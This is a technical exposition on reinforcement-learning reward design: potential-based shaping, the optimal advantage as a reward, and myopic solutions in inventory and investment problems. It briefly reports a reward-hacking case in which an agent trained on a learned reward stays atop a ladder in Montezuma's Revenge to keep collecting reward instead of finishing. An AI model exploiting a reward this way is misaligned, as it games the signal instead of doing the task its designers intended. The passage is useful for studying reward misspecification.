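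The allowed variation shrinks quickly as γ rises. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no lead can exceed 2, so with γ = 0.99 the state maxima must lie within about 0.02 of each other for the bound to guarantee anything.

When the lead is too small, the myopic agent may choose wrongly, but it loses at most γD/(1 − γ) in total. Its first reward is at least as high as any other policy's, and on each later step it falls short by at most D. If the maxima differ by at most 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.09, even if the sets of myopic and optimal actions differ in every state.

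### Designing rewards for short planning horizons

Designers may also want rewards that require little foresight because they may be easier to learn from. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) note that common algorithms converge faster when the discount factor γ is smaller. They treat γ as a fixed part of the environment, so they look for a reward function whose optimal policy would stay the same if γ were lower.

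The "subjective discount" of a reward function is defined for a target policy, the desired behaviour, which the designer is assumed to know already. It is the smallest number such that the target policy is optimal for every discount factor from that number up to the environment's own γ. In the two-state example, if the target policy is to wait and then collect, the subjective discount is about 0.4.

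A low subjective discount γ comes close to making the myopic choice optimal, but when actions tie on immediate reward, some myopic choices can still be suboptimal. In the earlier five-cell grid, moving down from the middle is optimal for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, but at γ = 0 it ties with moving up. If a target policy stays optimal as γ shrinks to 0, we know only that *some* myopic policy is optimal.

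Sowerby and colleagues therefore use a second criterion, the action gap, which is the difference in Q* between the best action and the second best. A learner that estimates Q* with some error can easily confuse these two actions if the gap is tiny. They find suitable rewards with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program keeps rewards between −1 and 1 and makes the target action better than every alternative by the largest possible margin, both at γ and at a chosen lower discount factor.

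The program checks only these two discount factors, but the definition of the subjective discount requires the target policy to be optimal across the whole range. An action can be optimal at both but not in between, as in the earlier example with a reward of 5 and a penalty of 6, so passing the check doesn't prove that the policy meets the definition.

Sowerby and colleagues' first test uses a small grid from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. An agent must reach a goal and avoid lava, and each move goes sideways 20% of the time. Of about 10 million random reward functions, only 5,000 made the target policy optimal. The researchers trained agents on these 5,000 with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q* from experience. Agents generally learned the target policy faster under rewards with a lower subjective discount.

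The lowest subjective discount in the random search was around 0.55, while the linear program reached effectively zero. The linear program's rewards were about −0.02 per step, 0.61 for the goal and −1 for lava. Under these rewards, the agent's preferred action matched the target policy on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, about 6% more than the 83,666 under the textbook's rewards of −0.04, 1 and −1.

But when Sowerby and colleagues varied the lower discount factor in the program, agents learned best at an intermediate value, not at zero. They suggest that this value may act as a kind of regularisation. The action gap may also matter. They required it to be at least 0.01 because they were concerned that it would shrink to zero as the subjective discount fell. In all these experiments, the learner used the environment's γ, so the results don't show how well an agent would do if it planned less far ahead.

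### What happens on a long chain

The second test uses a chain of 60 states with the goal at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and γ = 0.95. The table below gives the subjective discounts that Sowerby and colleagues report for six reward functions, using the minimum action gap of 0.01.

| Reward function | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none |
| −1 per step | 0.9249 |
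| +1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9238 |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.9510 |
| Separately chosen rewards at every third state | 0.8232 |
| Separately chosen rewards at every state | 0.2128 |

In the first row, moving right is optimal for every γ between 0 and 1, but the difference in value between the two actions at the left end is below the required gap. The goal is 59 steps from there and moving left only wastes a step, so the difference is 0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, the difference is γ⁵⁹, which is about 0.0485 at γ = 0.95 and falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.9249, the subjective discount in the second row. On this chain, the measure therefore largely reflects how quickly the action gap shrinks as γ falls.

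Agents learned more slowly from the goal reward than from either reward with a step penalty. This agrees with a result Koenig and Simmons proved in 1993. If a Q-learning agent's estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal, which can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states. With step penalties, actions it has already tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores more systematically. The penalties speed up learning even though they give every action the same immediate reward and so don't improve myopic choices.

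Adding a reward at every third state helped only when the rewards were well chosen. With −0.7 at each of these states, agents learned more slowly than with no intermediate rewards. Agents learned significantly faster with the linear program's rewards, which rose gradually towards the goal. When every state had its own reward, the linear program's intermediate rewards were all negative, so that collecting them would not be more attractive than reaching the goal. Another reward function that also gave every state its own value, but had an action gap near zero, did much worse.

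These designs all attach rewards to states, which makes the problem much harder than if rewards could depend on actions. On the chain, a reward of 0 for moving right and −1 for moving left satisfies the constant-maximum condition. A myopic agent then goes straight to the goal, and the action gap is 1 for every γ. More generally, anyone who knows the target policy can give a reward of 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for every other action.

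Rewards attached to states can't make moving right the single best choice everywhere on the chain with a constant maximum c, even if we credit each state's reward to the action that leads there. Every state that the agent enters by moving right would need a reward of c. But away from the left end, moving left also leads to such a state, so the two actions would tie. The rewards that the linear program finds therefore don't satisfy the constant-maximum condition and instead rely on knowledge of this particular environment.

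### Guarantees without a known environment

*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks in which some states are desirable and others undesirable. Policies are better if they reach the good states sooner and with higher probability while avoiding the bad ones for longer. The proposed rewards don't depend on the environment's transitions, and they guarantee that the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better by this partial ordering. The paper also reports fast learning with several algorithms. But the guarantee is for an agent that maximises its long-run return, and it doesn't imply that a myopic agent would choose the same actions.

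*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method that leads to the constant-maximum condition, although that is not its goal. The method chooses rewards between −R_max and R_max for a learner whose current policy is known, using a measure of how informative the rewards are over a single step. The measure is higher when actions that are better than the learner's average, as evaluated under a target policy, also receive above-average rewards.

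The measure is linear in the rewards, so each action whose reward affects it should receive either R_max or −R_max. Within a state, the coefficients on the rewards add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, and the action with that coefficient receives R_max. If they are all zero, the rewards in that state don't affect the measure, so the designer can give some action R_max there too. The highest reward can therefore be R_max in every state where the agent has a choice.

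Suppose a learner chooses with equal probability among three actions with advantages of 0, −1 and −10. Their average is about −3.7, so the first two actions receive R_max and the third receives −R_max. If the learner then drops the third action and chooses equally between the other two, the average rises to −0.5 and the second action also receives −R_max. At the first stage, a myopic agent could choose either of the first two actions, since both earn the same designed reward. An agent that plans ahead could do the same if the task never ends. If actions can end the task, though, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to keep going, because it can collect the positive maximum again, while a myopic agent may finish at once.

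## Using the optimal advantage as the reward

We can change the rewards of any task so that the highest average immediate reward is 0 in every state and the optimal policies stay the same. To do this, we subtract the optimal value of the current state from the reward and add the discounted optimal value of the next state. An action's average new reward is then its optimal advantage A*(s,a), so a myopic agent acts optimally. Subtracting each state's highest immediate reward instead can change the optimal policies.

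### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Reward shaping adds rewards to a task to guide a learning agent, but the added rewards can easily change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 per step and receives 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. Riding forward and back again therefore gains 1 each time, so doing this forever is better than finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

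Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the added reward has the form

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. This is potential-based shaping. In the bicycle example, where γ = 1, a designer who adds 3 for a step forward must then subtract 3 for a step back, so circling gains nothing.

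The proof starts from the Bellman equation. Let R be the reward for a single transition, which may depend on the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V*(s′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as its optimal action value and V* − Φ as its optimal value. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best actions don't change. The value of every other policy also falls by Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. With γ = 1, the proof also requires every run to end and Φ to be 0 in the absorbing state.

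Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can use a wider range of changes.

### Choosing the optimal value as the potential

Setting Φ = V* gives an expected shaped reward of

r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a).

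The table shows the calculation for the two-state example with γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | r | γE[V*(s′)] | V*(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | wait | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | collect | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | leave | 1 | 0 | 5 | −4 |

The best action in each state now has a reward of 0, so by the theorem for a constant maximum, the myopic actions are exactly the optimal ones. Knox and colleagues call this reward "highly shaped" because the immediate reward contains all the information an agent needs to act optimally.

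If transitions are random, individual shaped rewards can differ from A*. Suppose waiting reaches state 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the task with no reward. Then V*(1) is 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. Waiting gives a shaped reward of 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9 when it succeeds and −3.6 when it fails, which averages to 0, the A* of waiting. An agent that learns from experience must therefore try an action several times to estimate its A*, unless it receives A* itself as the reward.

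An agent that uses A* as its reward will find the same optimal actions with any discount factor. But the discount factor used to compute A* matters, because it determines V*. With γ = 0.3, waiting is worth only 1.5, so the reward is 0 for taking and −0.5 for waiting. Every agent that maximises this reward will take, however patient it is.

### Rewarding optimal actions equally and penalising all others

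A reward of 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others also makes myopic choice optimal, under any discount factor. It is simpler than A*, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad, which matters if the agent can't find an optimal policy.

With A* as the reward, an agent's total reward shows exactly how much its policy loses. To see this, write out the shaped rewards along a run:

(r₀ + γV*(s₁) − V*(s₀)) + γ(r₁ + γV*(s₂) − V*(s₁)) + …

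The term γV*(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does each later value. This leaves the original return minus V*(s₀). Averaging over runs of a policy π gives V^π(s₀) − V*(s₀), the policy's shortfall from the optimum.

In the two-state example, one imperfect policy takes in state 1 and gets 2. Another waits and then leaves, which is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With A* as the reward, the first scores −2.5 and the second 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, which preserves both their order and the difference of 1.1 between them. With the 0/−1 reward, the first scores −1 and the second −0.9, so the worse policy scores higher because its mistake comes a step later and is discounted.

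A* preserves this ranking only if the agent uses the original discount factor. If the agent uses 0.5 instead of 0.9, the second policy scores −2 and ranks above the first. Optimal policies still score 0, so changing the discount factor affects only the ranking among suboptimal policies.

The size of the penalties also matters for agents that choose an action less often the worse it is. A standard model, the Boltzmann-rational policy, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the agent takes in state 1 about 8% of the time and leaves in state 2 about 2% of the time. If we replace the reward with 0/−1, both probabilities rise to 27%.

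### Why the optimal action value counts the future twice

If the reward is Q* instead of the optimal advantage, a myopic agent still acts optimally, because the optimal action has the highest Q* in every state. But Q* already includes all later rewards, so an agent that plans ahead counts them again.

Suppose the reward for taking in state 1 is 5 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged. Taking is now optimal, because it is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.5. If we use these action values as rewards, taking gives 5 and ends the task. Waiting gives 4.5 and leads to state 2, where collecting gives 5. With γ = 0.9, the planning agent values waiting at 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so it wrongly chooses to wait.

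Waiting gives a higher return for any discount factor above 0.1, so giving future rewards even a little weight leads to the wrong choice. Q* happens to work as the reward in the original two-state example, where the optimal action also leads to further rewards. But only a discount factor of 0 guarantees the right choice in every task.

The constant-maximum theorem doesn't apply to Q* as a reward because the highest Q* in a state is V*(s), which generally differs between states. Subtracting V*(s) gives A*, whose maximum is 0 in every state, so the theorem applies. With A* as the reward in the variant, taking gives 0 and waiting gives −0.5. Collecting after waiting adds 0, so waiting is worse under every discount factor.

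### Rewarding the agent for being in valuable states

Designers often reward subgoals, such as picking up a key that opens a door. This resembles using V* as a reward, because it rewards the agent for being in a state from which it can do well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that mixing even a little of V* into the true reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

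Their example has three states. In the "common" state, the reward is 0, and an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability p. Success leads to an "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1 and the agent can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting, and V* measures how much more each starting state yields than this average.

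Suppose M = 100 and p = 0.01. The best the agent can do is repeat the full cycle, which takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst is to stay at the instrumental goal and get −1 per step forever.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β as the weight on V* in a mixture (1 − β)r + βV*. Adding a constant to this mixture doesn't change the best policy, so we can shift it to make the common state's mixed reward 0. With β = 0.03, the instrumental goal then gives about 1.94 and the terminal goal about 99.97. A full cycle averages only about 1.00 per step, so staying at the instrumental goal looks almost twice as good. In this example, a weight of slightly more than 2% on V* makes the worst policy look best.

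Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive degree of conflation, the same thing happens if M is large enough and p small enough. The proof covers only this three-state problem, but they expect similar trouble in environments where the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards but can often visit states that have high value and poor rewards.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key. Researchers trained agents on a reward function learned from human feedback, which gave high rewards for climbing. One agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of continuing. Finishing the level would have ended the game and its rewards, while the agent kept receiving rewards by staying on the ladder.

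A* contains the same information as V* about which states are valuable, but it avoids this problem because it rewards a gain in value only once. While the agent stays where it is, V*(s′) and V*(s) cancel, so A*, unlike V*, does not reward the agent for remaining in a valuable state. In the three-state example, the version of A* for average rewards is r − 0.97 + E[V*(s′)] − V*(s). Staying at the instrumental goal therefore gives −1.97 per step, while moving on gives 0.

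### All the rewards with the same optimal policies

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward function that has the same optimal policies as a given one in a fixed environment. A new reward R₂ qualifies if there is a function Ψ of states such that

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the original reward. Here Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward.

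We can rearrange this into a recipe. The expected new reward must have the form

r₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] − k(s,a),

where the penalty k(s,a) is 0 for optimal actions and positive for all others. Any choice of Ψ and any such penalties will do.

The original reward has Ψ = V* and penalties equal to −A*. Potential-based shaping changes Ψ but keeps the penalties. Choosing V* as the potential makes Ψ zero everywhere, so the shaped reward is the negated penalty, A*. The 0/−1 reward also has Ψ = 0, but it replaces every positive penalty with 1.

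The formula also shows when myopic choice is optimal. If Ψ is the same in every state, the first two terms don't depend on the action, so a myopic agent chooses optimally by avoiding penalties. If Ψ varies, the term −γE[Ψ(s′)] lowers the immediate reward of actions that lead to valuable states, and a myopic agent chooses optimally only if the penalties outweigh this effect.

Skalse and colleagues also show that the Boltzmann-rational policy determines the expected reward up to potential-based shaping. In the earlier example, the change to the penalties wasn't a form of shaping, so the agent made different mistakes under the 0/−1 reward. A perfectly optimal agent would behave the same under both rewards.

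Someone who sees only optimal behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent is maximising the original reward, A* or the 0/−1 reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study this ambiguity in methods that infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The ambiguity makes no difference while the environment stays the same, but the three rewards can lead to different behaviour if the environment changes.

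### What it costs to obtain the optimal advantage

To compute A* from the original reward, we need V*, and computing V* already solves the task. Using A* as the reward therefore moves the planning from the agent to whoever computes the reward, without making it any easier.

Using A* as the reward can still be useful if one party plans once and many simple agents act on the result. A* is more convenient than V* for such agents, because choosing an action with V* requires knowing where each action leads. If A* comes from another source, such as the judgments of people who already know how to do the task, nobody has to compute V*. Knox and colleagues point out that once A* is available, running a planning algorithm on it wastes computation and experience.

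### When the environment changes

A table of A* depends on the transitions used to compute it. Suppose that waiting in the two-state example begins to fail with probability 0.6, ending the task with no reward. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 and taking is worth 2, so taking is optimal. But the old table still gives 0 for waiting and −2.5 for taking, so an agent that uses it as the reward will still wait, even if it plans again with the new transitions. An agent with the original rewards could plan again and find that taking is better.

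The problem comes from storing the average. If we keep the old potential but calculate the shaped reward from the state the agent actually reaches, taking still gives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. Waiting gives 0 when it succeeds and −4.5 when it fails, which now averages −2.7, so even a myopic agent correctly chooses to take.

The myopic choice is correct here because the change didn't affect the value of state 2. If collecting also became less reliable, the old potential would be too high at state 2 and could mislead a myopic agent. An agent that plans ahead would still find the best policy, because the shaping theorem holds for any potential and any transitions.

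Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, identifies which changes to the transitions leave every advantage unchanged. The main theorem compares two environments with the same states, actions and discount factor. They have the same optimal actions for every reward r(s,a) if and only if each action has the same advantage in both, under every reward and every deterministic policy. A table of A* computed for any reward in one environment is then also exact for that reward in the other.

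A problem with two states shows that such changes exist. In the first environment, one action leads to state B with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.2, from either state. In the second environment, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 from state A, but 0.925 and 0.725 from state B. The choice of action now has half as much effect on the next state. But the agent also tends to stay longer in each state, which with γ = 0.8 exactly doubles the difference in value between the states. The two effects cancel, so all the advantages stay the same.

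An accidental change is very unlikely to balance like this. Batra shows that if all transition probabilities are positive and every state has m actions, the family of equivalent environments has only 1/m as many dimensions as the space of all environments. Even with two actions, a random change would almost never produce an environment in that family.

The theorem requires the advantages to remain valid for all rewards at once, which is more than we need for one task. In the two-state example, waiting remains optimal as long as it fails with probability below 5/9. With a failure probability of 0.2, the true advantage of taking is −1.6, not −2.5, but the old table still gives the right action.

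### Using an approximate potential

In practice, we may have only an estimate of V*. Suppose a potential Φ differs from V* by at most ε in every state, and a myopic agent maximizes the expected shaped reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the agent chooses the action a with the highest r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)].

Replacing Φ with V* changes this quantity by at most γε for each action. The chosen action can therefore be worse than the optimal one by at most 2γε: the estimate may be too high by γε for the chosen action and too low by γε for the optimal one. In other words, A* is at least −2γε at every step. A policy's total loss is the discounted sum of these shortfalls, so it is at most

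2γε + γ(2γε) + γ²(2γε) + … = 2γε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 1.8 when γ = 0.9, but it could be as high as 19.8 when γ = 0.99.

The loss can be this large. Suppose an agent can move to either of two states, X or Y, at every step. Moving to Y gives a reward of 0.18 and moving to X gives no reward, so with γ = 0.9 the optimal value of both states is 1.8. Let the estimate be 1.9 for X and 1.7 for Y. Moving to X then scores 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, and moving to Y scores 0.18 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.71. If the agent always breaks this tie by moving to X, it never gets any reward and loses the full 1.8.

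The same factor appears when an algorithm has to learn the transitions from samples. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give guarantees for a broad class of objectives, including some that penalise risk. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the samples needed to learn a policy within ε of the optimum is (2γ/(1 − γ))² times their bound for learning action values within ε, or 324 times when γ = 0.9. These are upper bounds, so an algorithm may need fewer samples.

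A rough estimate of V* can still work perfectly if its errors don't change the order of the actions. Ng and colleagues tested potentials on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, γ = 1, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. According to Klassen, they reasoned that each attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, and so estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

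Without shaping, every move gives a reward of −1. With this potential, except near the edges of the grid, a move towards the goal gives about −1 + 0.8/0.8 = 0 on average, and a move in the opposite direction gives about −2. Ng and colleagues also tried half the potential. Ten squares from the goal, this changes the estimate from −12.5 to −6.25, but moves towards the goal still give about −0.5 and moves away about −1.5. A myopic agent would go the right way with either potential, even though the general bound guarantees nothing when γ = 1.

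Planning further ahead reduces the effect of errors in Φ. If the agent plans H steps ahead on the shaped reward, the potentials of the states in between cancel, leaving H original rewards and an estimate of the last state's value. The error in that estimate is discounted by γᴴ, so an agent that replans at every step loses at most 2γᴴε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, planning ten steps ahead instead of one lowers the bound from 1.8 to about 0.70. An agent that plans over the whole task loses nothing, however inaccurate Φ is. An estimate of A* learned directly from people may not have the form of a shaped reward, so planning further ahead may not correct its errors.

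### The reward horizon and learning speed

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward horizon as how far ahead an agent must look to identify the best action from the rewards. A task has a reward horizon of H if, from any state the optimal policy may visit, solving an H-step version of the task gives the best first action with high probability. The noise in the returns must also be limited relative to the differences between policies.

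The original two-state example has a reward horizon of 2. From state 1, an agent looking one step ahead sees only that taking gives 2 and waiting gives 0, and it has to look two steps ahead to see the reward of 5. With A* as the reward, the horizon is 1, which is the myopic case.

A horizon of 1 is a slightly weaker condition than requiring myopic and optimal actions to match in every state, because it concerns only states that the optimal policy visits. The condition on noise is an additional requirement. The number of samples needed to tell two policies apart grows with the variance of their returns and falls with the square of the difference between their average returns. Even with A* as the reward, a learner can therefore need many samples to identify the best action if two actions have nearly equal advantages and the rewards are noisy.

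Laud and DeJong propose an algorithm that takes the reward horizon, H, as input. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, the algorithm tries every H-step policy from there, over many episodes, and records the first action of the best one. It stops once the agent can usually complete an episode without reaching an unfamiliar state. The number of episodes grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on how many states a good policy needs to visit, but not on the total number of states, so even a very large task can be manageable if its horizon is short.

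The exponential formula seems to give too few policies when transitions are random. With two actions, two possible next states for each action and a horizon of 3, Laud and DeJong count 32 policies. But a policy must specify an action for the first state, for each of two possible second states and for each of four possible third states, which makes seven choices and 2⁷ = 128 policies. The count is correct for a horizon of 1, where there is one policy per action. The error therefore makes long horizons look less demanding than they are, and correcting it would strengthen the case for short ones.

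Laud and DeJong also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning, which does not explicitly use the horizon. A simulated two-legged walker had to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time, taking about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping function that had worked well in their earlier work and varied how often the walker received the shaping reward. In one condition, it received the reward after every action. In others, it received the average reward over the last 5 or 15 actions after every 5 or 15 actions, respectively. The table shows how many episodes the walker needed to reach an average distance of 11 metres, based on ten runs per condition.

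| Shaping reward | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

More immediate feedback clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't confirm the exponential relationship, since extending the interval from 1 action to 15 only roughly tripled the learning time. Laud and DeJong also didn't measure the reward horizon directly. They assumed it matched the interval between shaping rewards, reasoning that a shaping function that worked so well must give fairly accurate feedback. Averaging over an interval also obscures which actions earned the reward, so part of the slowdown may come from vaguer feedback rather than the delay.

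## Rewards that split into a state part and an action part

Shaping with V* makes the myopic choice optimal, but computing V* is usually as hard as solving the task. In some problems, the reward function already contains a potential that works equally well, so a designer can identify it without planning.

Researchers in operations research, the field that studies decisions such as how much stock to order, have looked for problems of this kind for decades. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives three main conditions under which solving a one-period problem also solves the long-run problem:

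- The reward is a sum of a term for the action and a term for the state, r(s,a) = f(a) + g(s).
- The probabilities of the next states depend on the action but not on the current state.
- The agent can repeat the best action of the one-period problem forever.

The next state may depend on the action but not on the current state, the reverse of the condition for contextual bandits.

### Crediting each state to the action that led to it

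The agent can't change g(s₀), the state part of its first reward, but its first action influences g(s₁), its second action influences g(s₂), and so on. We can therefore regroup the return so that each action gets the credit for the state it leads to:

G = g(s₀) + [f(a₀) + γg(s₁)] + γ[f(a₁) + γg(s₂)] + …

Since the next state depends only on the action, the average of each bracket is a function of the action alone:

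h(a) = f(a) + γE[g(s′)].

No step can contribute more than the largest value of h, so an agent gets the highest possible return by choosing the action with that value at every step, as long as the action stays available. This reduces the long-run problem to the static problem of maximising h(a).

The regrouping is potential-based shaping with Φ = g, because adding γg(s′) − g(s) to the reward g(s) + f(a) gives f(a) + γg(s′). If every action is available in every state, the highest regrouped reward is the same in every state, so the constant-maximum condition holds.

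"Myopic" in this literature therefore means maximising the immediate regrouped reward. An agent that maximised the original immediate reward would choose the action with the highest f(a), which might not be the best action in the long run.

Sobel's conditions also cover games in which several players make decisions over time. The players can then repeat an equilibrium of a one-period game. According to Sobel, several models of competition between a few large firms satisfy the conditions.

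### How much stock to order

Suppose a shop orders stock at the start of each period. Demand is then 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability. A unit costs 1 to buy, each unit left over costs 1 to store, and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. Customers who don't get their unit wait for it, so the stock level can be negative. The discount factor is 0.9.

Let x be the stock before ordering and y the stock after. The shop pays y − x for the order, plus L(y), the expected cost of storage and shortages. If we treat y as the action, the cost splits into y + L(y), which depends on the action, and −x, which depends on the state. The next state is y minus demand, so it depends on the action alone.

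A unit left over at the end of the period saves the shop from buying one in the next period, which is worth 0.9 now. Average demand is 1, so the expected stock at the next order is y − 1, and the regrouped cost is

y + L(y) − 0.9(y − 1) = 0.1y + L(y) + 0.9.

The table compares the two costs, leaving out the constant 0.9.

| Stock after ordering, y | L(y) | Immediate cost from zero stock, y + L(y) | Regrouped cost, 0.1y + L(y) |
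|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.30 |

A manager who minimizes only this period's cost will stock one unit. The regrouped cost is lowest at two units, because the money spent on an unsold unit isn't lost. Starting from zero stock, always ordering up to two units has a total discounted cost of 21, while always ordering up to one unit costs about 26.7, or 27% more.

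The method fails if the shop must also pay a fixed charge for each delivery. The shop pays this charge only when y is greater than x, so the cost no longer splits into a state part and an action part.

### Why the starting state matters

*A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* (Köchel, 1985) corrected some oversights in Sobel's paper. Köchel showed by example that myopic policies need somewhat stronger assumptions to be optimal, and gave several ways to strengthen or change Sobel's assumptions to guarantee optimality from every initial state.

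The initial state matters because the best action may not be available there. If the shop starts with five units, it can't reduce its stock to two by ordering. This isn't a problem in this example because the regrouped cost rises with the stock level above two units. The cheapest available choice is therefore to order nothing, which is also the quickest way to get back to two units.

But suppose that demand is always exactly 1 and the regrouped cost is 0 at two units, 3 at three units, 2 at four units and higher at every other level. This could happen if the goods come on pallets that hold two units and a half-empty pallet is awkward to store. The shop starts with three units. Its cheapest available choice is to order one more, for a cost of 2. Demand then brings the stock back to three and the shop makes the same choice again, so its total cost is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If it instead orders nothing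 and accepts a cost of 3 once, the stock falls to two, and it can stay at that level for free from then on.

This example, constructed for illustration, has a cost that splits into a state part and an action part, transitions that depend only on the action, and a best level that the shop can maintain forever once reached. The myopic policy is optimal when the shop starts with two units or fewer, but not when it starts with three. The constant-maximum condition fails because the highest regrouped reward is 0 in states where level two is available and lower in the others, so an agent in one of those other states can gain by planning how to leave it.

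### When the state has a lasting effect

Sobel's condition that transitions depend only on the action rules out many ordinary problems, such as advertising, where this month's reputation affects next month's. We can relax the condition if the current state affects the next one in the same way whatever the agent does.

Suppose a firm's reputation s earns it s each month. Advertising at level a costs a², and next month's reputation is 0.8s + a. With γ = 0.9, a unit of reputation earns 1 now, 0.72 next month after fading and discounting, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57. If we use 3.57s as the potential instead of s, the shaped reward is

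0.9 × 3.57a − a² ≈ 3.21a − a².

The quantity to maximise no longer includes the current reputation, so the same level of advertising, about 1.6, is best in every state. If the firm counted only next month's earnings as the benefit of advertising, it would maximise 0.9a − a² and choose 0.45, less than a third of the best level.

Problems like this are called affine because the expected next state is a constant multiple of the current state plus a term that depends on the action. Sobel returned to them in 1990. The potential is still easy to find, but the designer now has to do a small part of the planning by working out how long the effect of a state lasts.

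### Rewards that scale with the state

In *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* (2010), Sobel and Wei identify further classes of problems with myopic solutions. In one class, the reward is homogeneous in the state, meaning that multiplying the state by some factor multiplies the reward by a fixed power of that factor. They illustrate their results with models of investment and revenue management.

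To see why homogeneity helps, consider a charity that pays out a fraction x of its fund each year, while the rest grows by 5%. The reward is the square root of the amount paid out, and γ = 0.9. A fund that is four times as large can pay out four times as much every year, which doubles every reward. The optimal value of a fund of size s must therefore be v√s for some number v, and the Bellman equation becomes an equation for that number:

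v = maxₓ [√x + 0.9v√(1.05(1 − x))].

The solution is v ≈ 2.59, and the best choice is to pay out about 15% of the fund each year, whatever its size. A charity that maximised only the immediate reward would pay out everything in the first year.

Sobel and Wei call an optimum myopic if it can be found by solving a series of static problems. The charity's problem fits this definition, but its static problem contains v, which accounts for all later rewards. Such a solution is easy to compute but is not myopic in the sense of ignoring those rewards.

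### Investors with logarithmic utility

One kind of investor can ignore the future entirely. Suppose an investor's wealth W is multiplied by a growth factor G₁ in the first period, G₂ in the second, and so on. The logarithm of final wealth is then a sum:

log W + log G₁ + log G₂ + …

If an investor wants to maximize the expected logarithm of final wealth, the reward in each period is log G, where G is the factor by which wealth grows in that period. The log of final wealth is the log of initial wealth plus the sum of these rewards. The fraction of wealth invested in a period affects only that period's reward, and being richer or poorer doesn't change the rewards available later. Market conditions may change over time, but a small investor doesn't influence them. The problem is therefore a contextual bandit with market conditions as the context, and the best choice for each period is also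 the best in the long run.

Other investors may need to plan. Suppose a share rises by 50% or falls by 40%, each with probability 0.5. If it rises, there is nothing to gain in the second period. If it falls, everyone can double their money in the second period. An investor who wants the highest expected wealth will buy the share if they look only one period ahead, because it gains 5% on average. With a starting wealth of 1, putting everything in the share gives an expected final wealth of

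0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.35,

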